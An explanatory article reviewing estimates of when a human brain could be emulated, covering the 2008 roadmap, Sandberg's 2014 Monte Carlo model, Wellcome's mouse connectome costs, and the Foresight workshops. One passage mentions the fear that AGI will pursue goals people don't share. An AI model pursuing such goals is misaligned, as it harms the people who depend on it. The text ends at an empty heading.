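# Expert estimates since 2020 of when a human brain could be emulated

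## What brain emulation requires and what dates were given before 2020

Whole brain emulation, usually called "uploading" in fiction, is a possible future technology in which a computer model reproduces how a brain works, neuron by neuron, and therefore behaves as the brain would. No one has yet faithfully emulated the brain of any animal, even a worm with 300 neurons. Neuroscientists who work towards it mostly want a brain they can inspect and disturb at will, or a way to test treatments before patients receive them. Philosophers and economists are interested because a human emulation would be a mind in software that people could copy, speed up or store as a backup, and the consequences for work and personal identity could be very large. Since 2020, several groups have published new estimates of when human brain emulation might happen and what it would cost.

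The field still uses a definition of emulation from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute after an expert workshop in 2007. Sandberg and Bostrom borrowed the word from computing, where an emulator imitates the internal operations of another machine. An emulation of a brain reproduces its internal causal dynamics, and the outward results follow from those, whereas a simulation matches only some of the brain's properties, typically its outward results.

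They also define the difference formally. Suppose a brain's state changes by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with its own state X and its own rule F simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Probably no model can meet this definition strictly, because even three neurons can behave chaotically, and two chaotic systems that start very slightly apart soon diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the noise already present in the brain, so that the emulation does something the original might have done.

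*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), which reassesses the field seventeen years later, keeps this definition and illustrates it by contrasting an emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The language model may write very much like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would contain the memory trace itself or report that there was none. The report also requires a "whole" brain emulation to include at least 90% of the brain's neurons.

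It is an open question how closely an emulation must match the brain's internal dynamics. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from broad modules of thought to quantum interactions. Their case that emulation is feasible depends on what they call scale separation, which means that details below some level stop mattering, much as a programmer can ignore the currents inside a chip. If brains have no such level, emulation is infeasible. In an informal poll, most participants in the 2007 workshop thought emulation would require levels 4 to 6. Level 4 is a network of spiking neurons, level 5 adds the electrical state of each small compartment of each neuron, and level 6 adds the concentrations of chemicals inside those compartments. Each more detailed level needs far more computing, so a forecaster's choice of level can move a date by decades.

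### Recording, mapping and modelling

Building an emulation takes three kinds of work: recording the brain's activity, mapping its wiring, and building and testing the model.

Researchers record neural activity in the living animal, either by inserting electrodes or by giving the neurons fluorescent indicators that light up under a microscope when the cells are active. The recordings help to set parameters that researchers cannot determine from the wiring alone, such as how strongly and how quickly a neuron responds. Researchers later check the model against the recordings. Recording alone is often not enough, because different circuits can produce identical activity, so researchers also switch chosen neurons on or off with light, a technique called optogenetics, and observe what the other neurons do.

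Mapping happens after death and produces a connectome, a map of all the neurons in a brain or brain region and the synapses (contact points) between them. Technicians first fix the brain with chemicals that hold its structure in place. For electron microscopy, the established method, they then cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick. The sections must be this thin because the finest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are only about 50 nanometres across. To trace them and see which neurons connect, researchers need voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of roughly 10 to 20 nanometres. In expansion microscopy, the alternative, technicians swell the tissue in a gel until a light microscope can resolve synapses. This method can also preserve labels for particular proteins, which give clues to how a synapse behaves that electron microscopy mostly misses.

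The microscope produces millions of image tiles, which software aligns into a single volume. Software then traces each neuron through the stack of images, a step called segmentation. It sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or merges two into one, and people correct these errors by hand, which is called proofreading. Schons estimates in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and can easily take 40 hours or more for a complex mouse neuron. At those rates, one person would need about thirty working years to proofread a whole fly brain and more than a million to proofread a mouse brain. The mouse figure is certainly too high, because about three quarters of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, where most cells are small and simple. Even so, the work would take so long that nobody plans to map a mouse brain with segmentation software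 that leaves this much of it to people.

In the last stage, modellers connect digital neurons according to the map, fit their parameters to the recordings, and ideally give the model a virtual body. They then test the model on behaviour and on activity not used in the fitting. The best data for this are aligned datasets, which combine recorded activity and a wiring map from the same individual, but these are very rare. Nobody can record a whole mammalian brain neuron by neuron, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that to remain extremely hard for the foreseeable future. A mouse or human emulation would therefore depend on structure-to-function translation, the unsolved problem of working out how neurons and synapses behave from their anatomy and molecules alone.

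The table gives the size of each brain and the largest share of its neurons that anyone has recorded at once, as reported by Zanichelli and colleagues and by Schons.

| Animal | Neurons | Tissue volume | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) | about 50% |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | under 0.1 mm³ | about 80% |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | under 0.1 mm³ | about 1% |
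| Mouse | about 70 million | 420–460 mm³ | 1–2% |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 1.2 million mm³ | close to 0% |

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. The human brain's volume is nearly 3,000 times that of a mouse, a larger ratio than for neurons because human neurons are less densely packed. Slicing, imaging and data storage all grow with volume, so scaling up a mouse budget by neuron count would underestimate those costs for a human.

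### Four events that an "emulation date" may mean

Forecasts in this field often sound as if they concern the same thing when they do not. A date may refer to any of these:

- a mouse connectome, which is a map of one mouse's brain and does not run;
- a human connectome, the same for one human brain;
- a generic human emulation, a running model of a typical human brain, pooled from many individuals and without any one individual's memories;
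- a personal emulation, a running model of one particular person that keeps that person's memories and character.

The roadmap already contains most of this distinction. Sandberg and Bostrom say that a complete scan is a milestone but not strictly an emulation. Their "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn as humans do. Their "individual" emulation must also retain most of the original brain's memories and skills, and resemble that brain more than any other.

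An emulation can come long after a connectome. Biologists published the wiring of the worm C. elegans in 1986, and there is still no convincing digital worm. The delay may be shorter for other species, because for most of those years researchers had no good way to record from or stimulate the worm's neurons. Even so, we can't get an emulation date by just adding a few years to a connectome date.

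The order of the events is not entirely settled either. A generic human emulation might not need any single person's complete connectome, if partial maps from many people and general rules of wiring are enough. A personal emulation needs a full scan of that person's brain, and the scan has to capture whatever stores memories, so on most assumptions it comes last.

### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom calculated how much computing power a real-time emulation of a human brain would need at each level of detail, and then the earliest year in which a given sum of money would buy it if past trends continued. They used two trends for computing per dollar, which grew tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for commodity computers. They did not forecast when everything emulation requires would be available.

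$1 million would buy enough computing power for a level 4 model, which needs 10¹⁸ operations per second, in 2019 on the fast trend and 2042 on the slow one. For level 5, which needs 10²² operations per second, the years were 2033 and 2068, and for level 6 they were 2044 and 2087. With $1 billion, the dates were about 11 years earlier on the fast trend and 19 years earlier on the slow one.

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* roughly concludes that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough. On the supercomputer trend, this holds at either budget. On the commodity trend, it barely holds, and only with the full billion dollars, which brings the date forward from 2068 to 2049. These dates are for hardware only. The roadmap lists scanning and inferring function from a scan as work to do, but gives no dates for either.

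### Sandberg's 2014 model and the year 2064

Six years later, in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) tried to combine the missing pieces in one calculation. A Monte Carlo model draws a random value for each unknown quantity from a range, computes the result, and repeats this many times to get a spread of outcomes. Each of his 100,000 runs went roughly as follows.

1. Draw a level of detail, centred on detailed electrophysiology and varying by about one level, and convert it into a computing requirement C.
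2. Draw a budget B between $1 million and $1 billion, with each order of magnitude equally likely. This money buys computing and nothing else.
3. Draw a curve M(t) for computing power per dollar, by fitting an S-shaped curve to a random resample of historical data. Hardware arrives in the first year when M(t) × B reaches C.
4. Draw a year within the next three decades when serious work on scanning begins. Scanning succeeds after a further period with a mean of about 10 years and a standard deviation of 10.
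5. Draw the time that neuroscience needs to turn a scan into a running model. This starts from the same year but has a standard deviation of 30 years, because Sandberg considered it the hardest part to estimate.

Brain emulation arrives when the last of its requirements (hardware, scanning and neuroscience) is ready. The median date was 2064, with a quarter of the dates before 2053 and a quarter after 2080. Only 2.4% fell before 2040.

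In Sandberg's model, 2064 is the median arrival date among only the runs in which emulation arrives. In 20% of runs, the computing curve flattens out before it reaches the requirement. Across all runs, 40% have succeeded by 2064, and the share reaches 50% around 2070. The table shows the same correction for the two other computing curves that Sandberg tried. Its last column is calculated from his figures.

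| Computing curve | Runs that never get enough hardware | Middle half of successful runs | Median of successful runs | Share of all runs successful by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, newer data (main result) | 20% | 2053–2080 | 2064 | 40% |
| S-curve, older data (first versions) | 51% | 2047–2074 | 2059 | about 25% |
| Pure exponential | none | 2101–2129 | 2115 | 50% |

The second row's median is five years earlier than the main result, but fewer than half of its runs ever succeed, so emulation never becomes more likely than not in that row. Sandberg warns against treating the failure rates as serious bounds. The rates also leave out the possibility that brains cannot be emulated for some other reason, because he assumes that the scientific problem has a solution.

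The economist Robin Hanson objected on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the S-curve in the first version has the cost of computing approach an absolute floor by about 2040. He saw this as the paper's main weakness. The pure exponential has no floor, but a single exponential fitted to the whole historical record follows the slow long-run trend and misses the faster growth after 2000, so hardware arrives much later. With a steeper exponential, hardware would arrive earlier and the date would depend on scanning and neuroscience, where the inputs are, in Sandberg's words, "the author's own guesses".

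The 2064 date is for a running human emulation, not a connectome. Sandberg specifies one emulation running in real time, from a scan of at least one human brain. The definition includes no test of whether the emulation keeps that person's memories, so the date could apply to either a generic or a personal emulation. The model also implies a date for the human scan. If serious work is equally likely to begin in any of the thirty years, the scan is done by about 2040 in the average run of the model, more than two decades before the median date for the emulation.

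Hardware was the last requirement met in 56% of runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Faster scanning alone would therefore barely change the 2064 figure. It would matter more if good scans also sped up neuroscience, an effect Sandberg suggests adding but did not model. His model also leaves out the cost of scanning, so a project can afford a human emulation as soon as it can afford the computer.

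## The 2023 Wellcome estimate for a mouse connectome

Sandberg's 2014 model included a scanning time but no cost. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds health research, published cost and time estimates for mapping a mouse brain. The estimates cover mapping but not emulation, though later forecasters, including Schons, have used them as a baseline.

Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* is a plan for mapping a whole mouse brain at electron-microscope resolution. Its lead author appears to be Gregory Jefferis, who maps fly brains in Cambridge, since Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2023 work under his name that matches the plan. Wellcome says the plan draws on the literature and the opinions of "key thought leaders", whom it does not name in the summary.

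Wellcome concluded that a whole mouse connectome "should be a goal on a 10-15 year timeline", or between 2033 and 2038. This advice to funders was conditional on targeted investment to reduce the uncertainty about costs and dates, and on cutting manual proofreading from the roughly 100,000 person-years it might take with 2023 technology. Wellcome also asked for many smaller maps of mouse tissue in which researchers had recorded activity or labelled molecules, because a single wiring map would be much less useful without them.

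Schons's 2026 essay, *Building Brains on a Computer*, reports the estimate as $200–300 million for imaging, $7–21 billion for proofreading and up to 17 years for the whole project. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Andrew Payne, 2024) adapts the same estimate and splits it into stages. Payne works at E11 Bio, a nonprofit developing a cheaper way to map brains, so he has some reason to stress how expensive the established way is.

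| Stage | Cost | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging with 20 electron microscopes | $200–300 million | about 5 years |
| Alignment and segmentation | $800 million | 2 years |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | 7–15 years |

If each stage had to finish before the next began, the project would take 14 to 22 years, so the 17-year maximum presumably assumes that proofreaders start on regions the microscopes have already covered. The durations are also less reliable than the total costs. Payne says proofreading would cost $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years, which comes to $14–30 billion, not the stated $7–21 billion. Schons gives the same $7–21 billion total, so the error is probably in the yearly figures. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* summarizes the whole estimate as about 15 years and $10 billion, which omits the threefold range in the cost of proofreading, the largest expense.

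### Checking the imaging estimate

At a resolution of 10 nm, an image of a cubic millimetre of brain contains 10¹⁵ voxels, which take up one petabyte (1,000 terabytes) at one byte per voxel. A mouse brain has a volume of a little under 500 mm³, so images of the whole brain would fill about 500 petabytes, the figure that Schons takes from Wellcome.

The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate their effective speed at 100 to 200 million voxels per second, after allowing for downtime and sample changes. Twenty of these microscopes would need about four years to image a mouse brain at the higher speed and about eight at the lower. Wellcome's five-year estimate corresponds to about 160 million voxels per second, which is a little optimistic but within the range.

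The imaging budget also looks plausible, if the project can keep its microscopes in steady use. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) prices one multi-beam microscope at $4 million, so twenty would cost $80 million. Zanichelli and colleagues say that three to five years of maintenance costs about as much as the instrument itself. The microscopes and their maintenance would therefore cost $160 million, leaving $40–140 million for staff, sample preparation and other costs.

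However, Zanichelli and colleagues also report that advanced instruments cost $1,000 to $5,000 per hour to run. At those rates, running twenty microscopes continuously for five years, a total of nearly 880,000 hours, would cost $0.9–4.4 billion. Wellcome's budget allows only about $230–340 per hour. A dedicated facility might achieve that by spreading the purchase price over far more hours of use than an ordinary laboratory does, but nobody has yet run one on this scale.

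Payne, citing Wellcome, says that storing the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, several times the cost of taking them. He suggests compressing the data as it comes off the microscopes.

These extra costs reduce proofreading's share of the total below the figures often quoted for the Wellcome estimate. Payne puts the share at more than 95%, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) puts it at over 97%. A share of 97% is about right if imaging is the only other cost. With Payne's own $800 million for alignment and segmentation, the share is 86% at the low end of the proofreading range and 95% at the high end. Adding $1 billion for storage lowers the low-end share to 77%. Proofreading is still by far the largest cost, but even if it were free, a mouse map made this way would cost one or two billion dollars.

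### The cost of manual proofreading

Proofreading a mouse's 70 million neurons for $7–21 billion works out to $100–300 per neuron. In the same essay, however, Schons estimates that proofreading one rodent neuron takes 40 hours or more and costs about $1,000. At $1,000 and 40 hours per neuron, the whole brain would cost $70 billion and take 1.4 million person-years (at 2,000 working hours per year).

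Much of the gap arises because the figures cover different neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues give the 40 hours for the local axon of a pyramidal neuron in the cortex, one of the hardest cases. The average over all 70 million neurons should be far lower, because roughly 60% are in the cerebellum and most of those take much less work.

The hourly price of the work explains some of the rest. At a wage of $10 an hour, 40 hours cost $400, but Zanichelli and colleagues say the price charged for such a neuron is $500 to $1,000. The $1,000 in Schons's essay is therefore the top of the range for a difficult cell.

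The table combines these assumptions. Its lower two rows assign no hours to the cerebellum and the full 40 hours to each of the roughly 28 million remaining neurons.

| Neurons that take 40 hours | Price per neuron | Person-years | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 70 million | $1,000 | 1.4 million | $70 billion |
| All 70 million | $400 | 1.4 million | $28 billion |
| Only those outside the cerebellum | $1,000 | 560,000 | $28 billion |
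| Only those outside the cerebellum | $400 | 560,000 | $11.2 billion |

Only the last row falls within Wellcome's range of $7–21 billion for the brain. At $1,000 for every neuron outside the cerebellum, the total is still too high, so a cost of $1,000 for a hard neuron is consistent with that range only if many of those neurons cost less. An average of $750 or less would be enough, which is plausible if the 40 hours describe a hard case. This is a reconstruction, and Wellcome may have calculated its range differently.

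The labour estimates are harder to reconcile. Wellcome's summary gives about 100,000 person-years, or just under 3 hours per neuron. Mineault and colleagues, citing the same Wellcome roadmap, give 300,000 to 1 million person-years, or roughly 9 to 29 hours per neuron.

The cost estimate of $7–21 billion fits 300,000 to a million person-years of labour better than it fits 100,000. At $7 billion for 300,000 person-years, each costs about $23,000, and at $21 billion for a million, each costs $21,000. Both work out to $10–12 an hour, close to the wage that Zanichelli and colleagues use. With only 100,000 person-years, each would cost $70,000 to $210,000. So the cost estimate is most likely based on cheap labour and long hours, and the figure of 100,000 person-years seems to come from a different or more optimistic calculation.

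Proofreading of real tissue doesn't show which is right. Mineault and colleagues report that proofreading the adult fly took 33 person-years. Scaling this up to a mouse gives 16,500 person-years by number of neurons, or about 215,000 by volume, if Payne is right that a mouse brain is some 6,500 times larger than a fly's. Volume is probably the better guide, since most errors occur along thin branches, and a mouse neuron has far more branch length to check than a fly neuron.

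Zanichelli and colleagues also describe a reconstruction of a cubic millimetre of human cortex, published in 2024, on which expert reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron. That is close to the 3 hours implied by Wellcome's summary. But long axons extend beyond a block of that size, so the reviewers had only part of each neuron to check. The 40-hour figure also covers only the local part of the axon. In a whole brain, proofreaders would have to follow each axon to its end, which could take more than 40 hours for neurons with long axons.

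By any of these figures, proofreading is too big a job to do by hand. If 300,000 person-years of work took 7 years, or a million took 15, the project would need between 40,000 and 70,000 full-time proofreaders. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that at most 5,000 people in the world work in fields that overlap with brain emulation. Wellcome didn't propose hiring that many proofreaders, and its proofreading estimate is best read as what the project would require without better software.

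The choice of baseline therefore affects how much credit later advances deserve. For proofreading to cost $1 billion in total, it has to cost about $14 per neuron, a 7- to 21-fold reduction from Wellcome's figures and a 70-fold reduction from $1,000. Schons now thinks new methods could deliver the entire map for about $100 million, or less than $1.50 per neuron for all stages combined.

### BRAIN CONNECTS

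The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs the largest public effort to map a mouse brain, through its brain research programme, the BRAIN Initiative. In 2021 the initiative held workshops with the Department of Energy on how to map a whole mouse brain (NIH BRAIN Initiative, 2021), and in 2023 it launched BRAIN CONNECTS (BRAIN Initiative Connectivity Across Scales). According to Schons, BRAIN CONNECTS aims to scan about one thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

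One thirtieth of a mouse brain is about 15 mm³. The MICrONS consortium spent years on a single cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex (The New York Times, 2025). The team cut the block into 28,000 slices and charted 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. Schons says that proofreading of that cubic millimetre is still under way. The 2028 target is for scanning, which researchers already know how to scale up, so meeting it would be little evidence that proofreading can keep pace.

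The programme funds several centres. The Allen Institute in Seattle leads one and is developing a pipeline that could handle the entire mouse brain. Other groups are building up to that scale on single regions. Drug Target Review's *Documenting the mammalian brain using machine learning* describes a project in which Harvard and Princeton are each using a 91-beam microscope to image the mouse hippocampal formation, a region important for memory, and Viren Jain's team at Google Research will trace the neurons. The team expects 10 petabytes of images and says a whole brain would produce 50 times as much, which matches Wellcome's 500 petabytes. At the speeds Zanichelli and colleagues give, two such microscopes could scan the hippocampal region in well under two years.

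If the infrastructure were ready by the 2033 target and imaging then took the five years Wellcome estimated, the last images would arrive in 2038, at the end of Wellcome's window. Proofreaders could begin before then, but with 2023 methods they would still be working on the connectome in the 2040s.

Wellcome's own funding has been modest compared with its plan. In 2024 it awarded funding to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, which had asked for £15.2 million of equipment, including the UK's first multi-beam electron microscope. Wellcome's plan calls for twenty such microscopes. The laboratory's four aims cover learning in flies, the brains of more complex insects, the shared architecture of vertebrate brains, and the regions beneath the mouse cortex that link sensation to movement. They do not include mapping a whole mouse brain.

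### When researchers expect a mouse map

Leading figures in connectomics have been more willing to say that a mouse map is possible than to say when it will exist. Abbott, Bock and colleagues (2020) made the case for the project in *The Mind of a Mouse*, three years before Wellcome did. The paper's contacts were Jain and Jeff Lichtman, a Harvard neuroscientist who has spent decades developing brain mapping. The group hoped to finish a map in years rather than decades, but set no year. They also noted that an advisory committee to the NIH director had named a whole mouse connectome as a transformative project, though five of the group sat on that committee, which weakens the support.

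Progress since then has made researchers more confident, but their predictions are no more specific. BioTechniques' *Mapping the brain* describes a map of every connection in the mouse brain as Lichtman's ultimate goal. In April 2025 Davi Bock, who also co-wrote the 2020 paper, told The New York Times that a whole mouse map was "totally doable". That month Princeton University (2025) reported that Thomas Macrina, a former doctoral student of the connectomics pioneer Sebastian Seung, thought methods had become much faster and more efficient over the preceding years. Macrina now runs Zetta AI, which aligns, traces and proofreads brain images for research groups, so he knows the work at first hand but also has a commercial interest in it.

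Payne is the exception, predicting in December 2024 that an entire mouse connectome would be finished within five years, by the end of 2029. His forecast depends on E11 Bio's method removing human proofreading as a bottleneck, and on the volume it can image growing about tenfold every year. It is more the schedule of one organisation, which was also looking for partners, than a view about the field. It would put the finished map four years before BRAIN CONNECTS expects to have its infrastructure in place.

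The other estimate, "10 to 15 years", appears in *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, an article from the McGovern Institute, a brain research institute at MIT. Although the article is about uploading minds, the estimate is for mapping a mouse connectome, not for emulating a mouse. The sentence before it describes the six years that hundreds of scientists spent mapping a fly's brain, and the estimate is for doing "the same in the mouse".

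The article attributes the figure only to "researchers". The range is identical to the one Wellcome set as a goal in 2023 and may simply be repeated from there. If so, a recommendation that depended on new investment and much less manual work has become a plain prediction, and its starting point has moved later. Wellcome's range ends in 2038, but the McGovern Institute writes of "another" 10 to 15 years in an article that cites research from late 2025. Counted from then, the map would arrive between about 2035 and 2040.

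## The Foresight workshops of 2023 and 2024

Wellcome's plan went only as far as mapping a mouse brain, but participants at two workshops estimated when a human brain emulation could be running and how much it would cost. The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit that supports technologies too speculative for most funders, held the first workshop in Oxfordshire in May 2023, with about 30 people, and the second in Berkeley in May 2024, with about 60. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, chaired both with Allison Duettmann, Foresight's chief executive.

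Foresight held the meetings because many people had moved their forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) earlier. AGI is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, and some researchers fear that it will pursue goals people don't share. In Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), Duettmann suggests that an emulation based directly on a human brain should have human values from the start, so nobody would need to specify them. She says a concerted effort might produce emulations in time to make AGI less dangerous, provided that AGI is not extremely close, the effort can speed emulation up a great deal, and the speed-up does not create new risks. Some participants worried about the last condition, because the neuroscience behind emulation could also help AGI developers.

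Participants therefore asked how fast emulation could arrive if people tried hard, rather than when it will arrive. They also had a rough deadline in mind, the arrival of AGI. In an informal poll in 2023 on whether AGI would emerge within 2, 5, 10 or 20 years, their answers varied widely but leaned towards taking short timelines seriously. Lisa Thiergart, an AI safety researcher, told the meeting she had cut her own estimate for the arrival of dangerous AI from ten years to five.

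### Five, ten and fifty years

Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain-preservation company, gave the earliest date at the Oxfordshire meeting. He argued that a human upload might be possible within five years, by 2028. Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, had learned to handle language, and McIntyre suggested that they could also learn the "structural language" of the brain. If so, a network could do much of the work of inferring from a scan how neurons behave. The scan, covering every synapse in a human brain, would take a year and cost less than $100 million. Researchers would practise on simpler brains first. They would also make the whole pipeline differentiable, so that errors in the final model could be used to correct every earlier step automatically.

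The price of the scan is the easiest part to check. In the same year, Wellcome budgeted $200–300 million just to image a mouse brain. A human brain has nearly 3,000 times the volume, so McIntyre's scan would have to be more than 5,000 times cheaper per cubic millimetre. Electron microscopes are far too expensive for that. The scan would need a method like the X-ray imaging of expanded tissue that Logan Collins, a researcher at Washington University, proposed at the same meeting. A year later, Collins was still starting with small samples.

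To learn how structure relates to activity, a network needs data from brains in which researchers have measured both, and such aligned datasets are very rare. McIntyre also pointed out that synapses keep changing while a scan is static, and suggested developing transformers with unlimited memory for past input. Nobody knows how long that research would take. The five-year estimate is best read as the time needed if every step works more or less at the first attempt.

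David Dalrymple, then at Oxford, assumed that advanced AI was ten years away and looked for an uploading plan that might fit that timeline. He ruled out "neural dust" (tiny implanted sensors read by ultrasound) and electron microscopy with stains that bind to fats. He preferred expansion microscopy combined with fluorescent antibodies, which could show the receptors at each synapse. Machines would slice the brain and distribute the slices among many microscopes running in parallel, and AI would fill in the model's parameters from the images. Researchers would check those parameters by experimenting on living slices of human brain and on organoids (small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells).

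Dalrymple's plan measures more of the brain's chemistry than a plain wiring map does, which leaves less for a network to infer. He still saw unsolved problems, including how to trace axons. His ten years are a deadline for the plan rather than an estimate of how long it would take, so they are not a forecast of a human upload by 2033.

One working group allowed 50 years, or until about 2073, for a complete computational model of the brain that includes glia, the brain cells that are not neurons. It put the cost of a preliminary attempt at $3 million. Renaud Jolivet, a neuroscientist at Maastricht University, had told the meeting that glia make up 80% of the cells in the cortex and contribute to its computation, but that modellers have largely ignored them.

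Barry Bentley, a bioengineer, said that in the worm C. elegans, only about 1% of the pairs of neurons whose activity is correlated have a synapse between them, which suggests that neurons also communicate by other routes. The figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, since two neurons can be correlated because they share an input or because a chain of synapses links them. But neurons do send some signals outside synapses, and a wiring map doesn't show these.

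The gap between 5 and 50 years mostly reflects disagreement about how much biological detail an emulation needs. If glia adjust neurons slowly and in ways that a few parameters can capture, an emulation can be built without a full model of them. If individual glial cells do computation that matters for memory or behaviour, a scan that ignores them will miss part of the mind. This is the question of scale separation from the 2008 roadmap, and the workshop participants could not settle it. The glial group also aimed for a physiologically accurate model that could help researchers study diseases, which may be more than emulation requires.

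Other speakers' views differed greatly from McIntyre's. Niccolò Zanichelli doubted that static wiring maps or recordings from brain implants could reconstruct a human brain in detail. Robin Hanson, the economist who had criticised Sandberg's 2014 model, suggested only that an age of emulations could begin in the next century. Participants voted to give the largest development grant, $3,000, to a survey of imaging methods.

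### The 2024 cost and time estimates

Participants at the Berkeley meeting produced a fuller set of figures, by a process Rao (2024) describes in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*. After three rounds of talks, they voted on which approaches to discuss and sorted themselves into groups. The groups reported back, and everyone combined the costs, timelines and bottlenecks into one comparison. Rao calls the results "ballpark estimates, for comparative purposes only", notes that participants reached no unanimous consensus on timelines or details, and gives no calculations behind the estimates.

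Two of the approaches concern emulation. In the wiring-based or "hi-fi" approach, researchers map a brain, work out how its neurons behave and run the resulting model. In the "lo-fi" approach, they train a machine-learning model on recordings of brain activity and behaviour, without working out the underlying mechanisms. The table shows the figures from the comparison alongside those in Rao's summaries of individual projects. The dates assume that fully funded work began at the time of the workshop.

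| Target | Cost in the comparison | Time in the comparison | Implied date | Project summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, wiring-based | $2–4 billion | about 10 years of research and about 5 of construction | 2039 | "billions" for the connectome; 5–15 years for human data |
| Mouse, activity-trained | $20 million or more | 4 years | 2028 | $5–10 million for mouse studies |
| Macaque, activity-trained | $100 million | 5–6 years | 2029–2030 | none |
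| Human, activity-trained | $1–2 billion | 7 years | 2031 | up to 20 years |

The two sets of figures differ most on activity-trained human models, with one giving seven years from the workshop (2031) and the other twenty (2044). The twenty-year figure is for "comprehensive" human modelling, so the seven-year figure may be for something cruder, but Rao doesn't define either kind of model. The two mouse figures might differ for a similar reason, with $5–10 million paying for studies and $20 million for a finished model.

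The timeline for the wiring-based route appears in three versions. The comparison gives ten years of research and five of construction, a short list just before it gives only "10 years", and the project summary puts human data 5 to 15 years away. If the data took 15 years, the comparison's 15-year total would leave no time for construction. Adding five years of construction to the range for the data puts the emulation between 2034 and 2044, which probably reflects the participants' views better than any single year.

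The cost of the wiring-based route is harder to defend. The same project group estimated that a mouse connectome would cost $30–400 million. Scaled by volume, a human connectome would cost between about $80 billion and $1 trillion. For that to fall to $2–4 billion, the cost per cubic millimetre would have to drop between 20-fold and about 500-fold after the mouse project. The reduction would actually have to be larger, because the $2–4 billion also covers working out the neurons' function and running the emulation efficiently. Rao mentions that a dedicated X-ray facility might cost only $10–20 million to build, which would help, but the project would still have to store the images and trace the neurons in them.

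The workshop's cost range for the mouse was far below Wellcome's estimate of a year earlier, which, as Schons reports it, was at least $7.2 billion for imaging and proofreading, or 18 times the top of the workshop's range. A project with $400 million could pay for Wellcome's imaging but would have very little left for proofreaders, so the group must have expected software to do almost all of the proofreading. It expected mouse data within 2 to 5 years. The two-year mark passed in May 2026 without a whole mouse connectome.

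For activity-trained models, the estimated cost rises only 50- to 100-fold from mouse to human, although a human has about 1,200 times as many neurons. This estimate could be right, because the group planned to skip low-level detail and record only part of the brain's activity. But by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, a model that predicts what a brain does without reproducing its internal dynamics is a simulation, not an emulation. The 2031 and 2039 dates may therefore be for different kinds of achievement. Neither estimate includes a test of whether the model keeps a particular person's memories, so neither is clearly a date for a personal emulation.

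### Who made the estimates

The Foresight Institute chose whom to invite, and it looked for people who wanted emulation to happen soon. In its invitation to the Berkeley meeting, *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024), it asked researchers, entrepreneurs and funders which technologies could advance "soon enough to matter" if AGI was close. A neuroscientist who thinks human emulation is a century away, or impossible, would have had little reason to go. More than half of the people listed for the 2023 meeting also appear on the 2024 list, so the two workshops weren't independent samples.

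Some participants also stood to gain from optimistic estimates, including staff of Nectome, Payne's organisation E11 Bio, and Eon Systems, a company working on emulation. Foresight funds neurotechnology projects, and at the 2023 meeting participants pitched proposals and voted on which should get money. People seeking support for a project have an incentive to make it look affordable, and may do so without noticing.

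Each figure may come from far fewer than 60 people. Rao names three people for the wiring-based project (Zanichelli, Isaak Freeman and Michael Andregg) and seven for the activity-trained one. Freeman and Zanichelli later worked on the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, and Sandberg was one of its expert collaborators, according to the report's *Contributors* (2025). Any agreement between that report and the workshop is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent groups would be.

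This bias would be hard to avoid entirely. Zanichelli and colleagues put the number of people working on brain emulation worldwide at fewer than 500, and most of them presumably chose the field because they think it can succeed. Polling neuroscientists in general would reduce the bias, but many of the respondents would know less about the methods. In a talk at Berkeley, Sandberg did urge participants to take critics seriously, by treating "naysayers" as an unpaid focus group and answering them with clearer definitions of success.

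The estimates also depend on funding that nobody has promised. This explains much of the gap between them and Sandberg's own 2014 estimates, which were much later and allowed up to three decades before serious work on scanning began. In the Berkeley estimate, work starts immediately, and imaging, data processing and structure-to-function translation take about ten years in total. Translation is the least predictable of these steps, since no one has done it convincingly for any animal.

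The figures are still useful for comparing the two routes. Participants expected the activity-trained route to be about eight years faster in the main comparison, but its cost advantage at human scale is small, since the ranges of $1–2 billion and $2–4 billion meet. The 15-year estimate for the wiring-based route is also informative because the participants had reason to give a low number, as they hoped to have emulations in time for AGI. Yet Rao lists among this route's risks that it may take longer than short AGI timelines allow. The date of 2039 is therefore more useful as an estimate of the earliest plausible date than as a forecast of the likely one.

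### Later workshops

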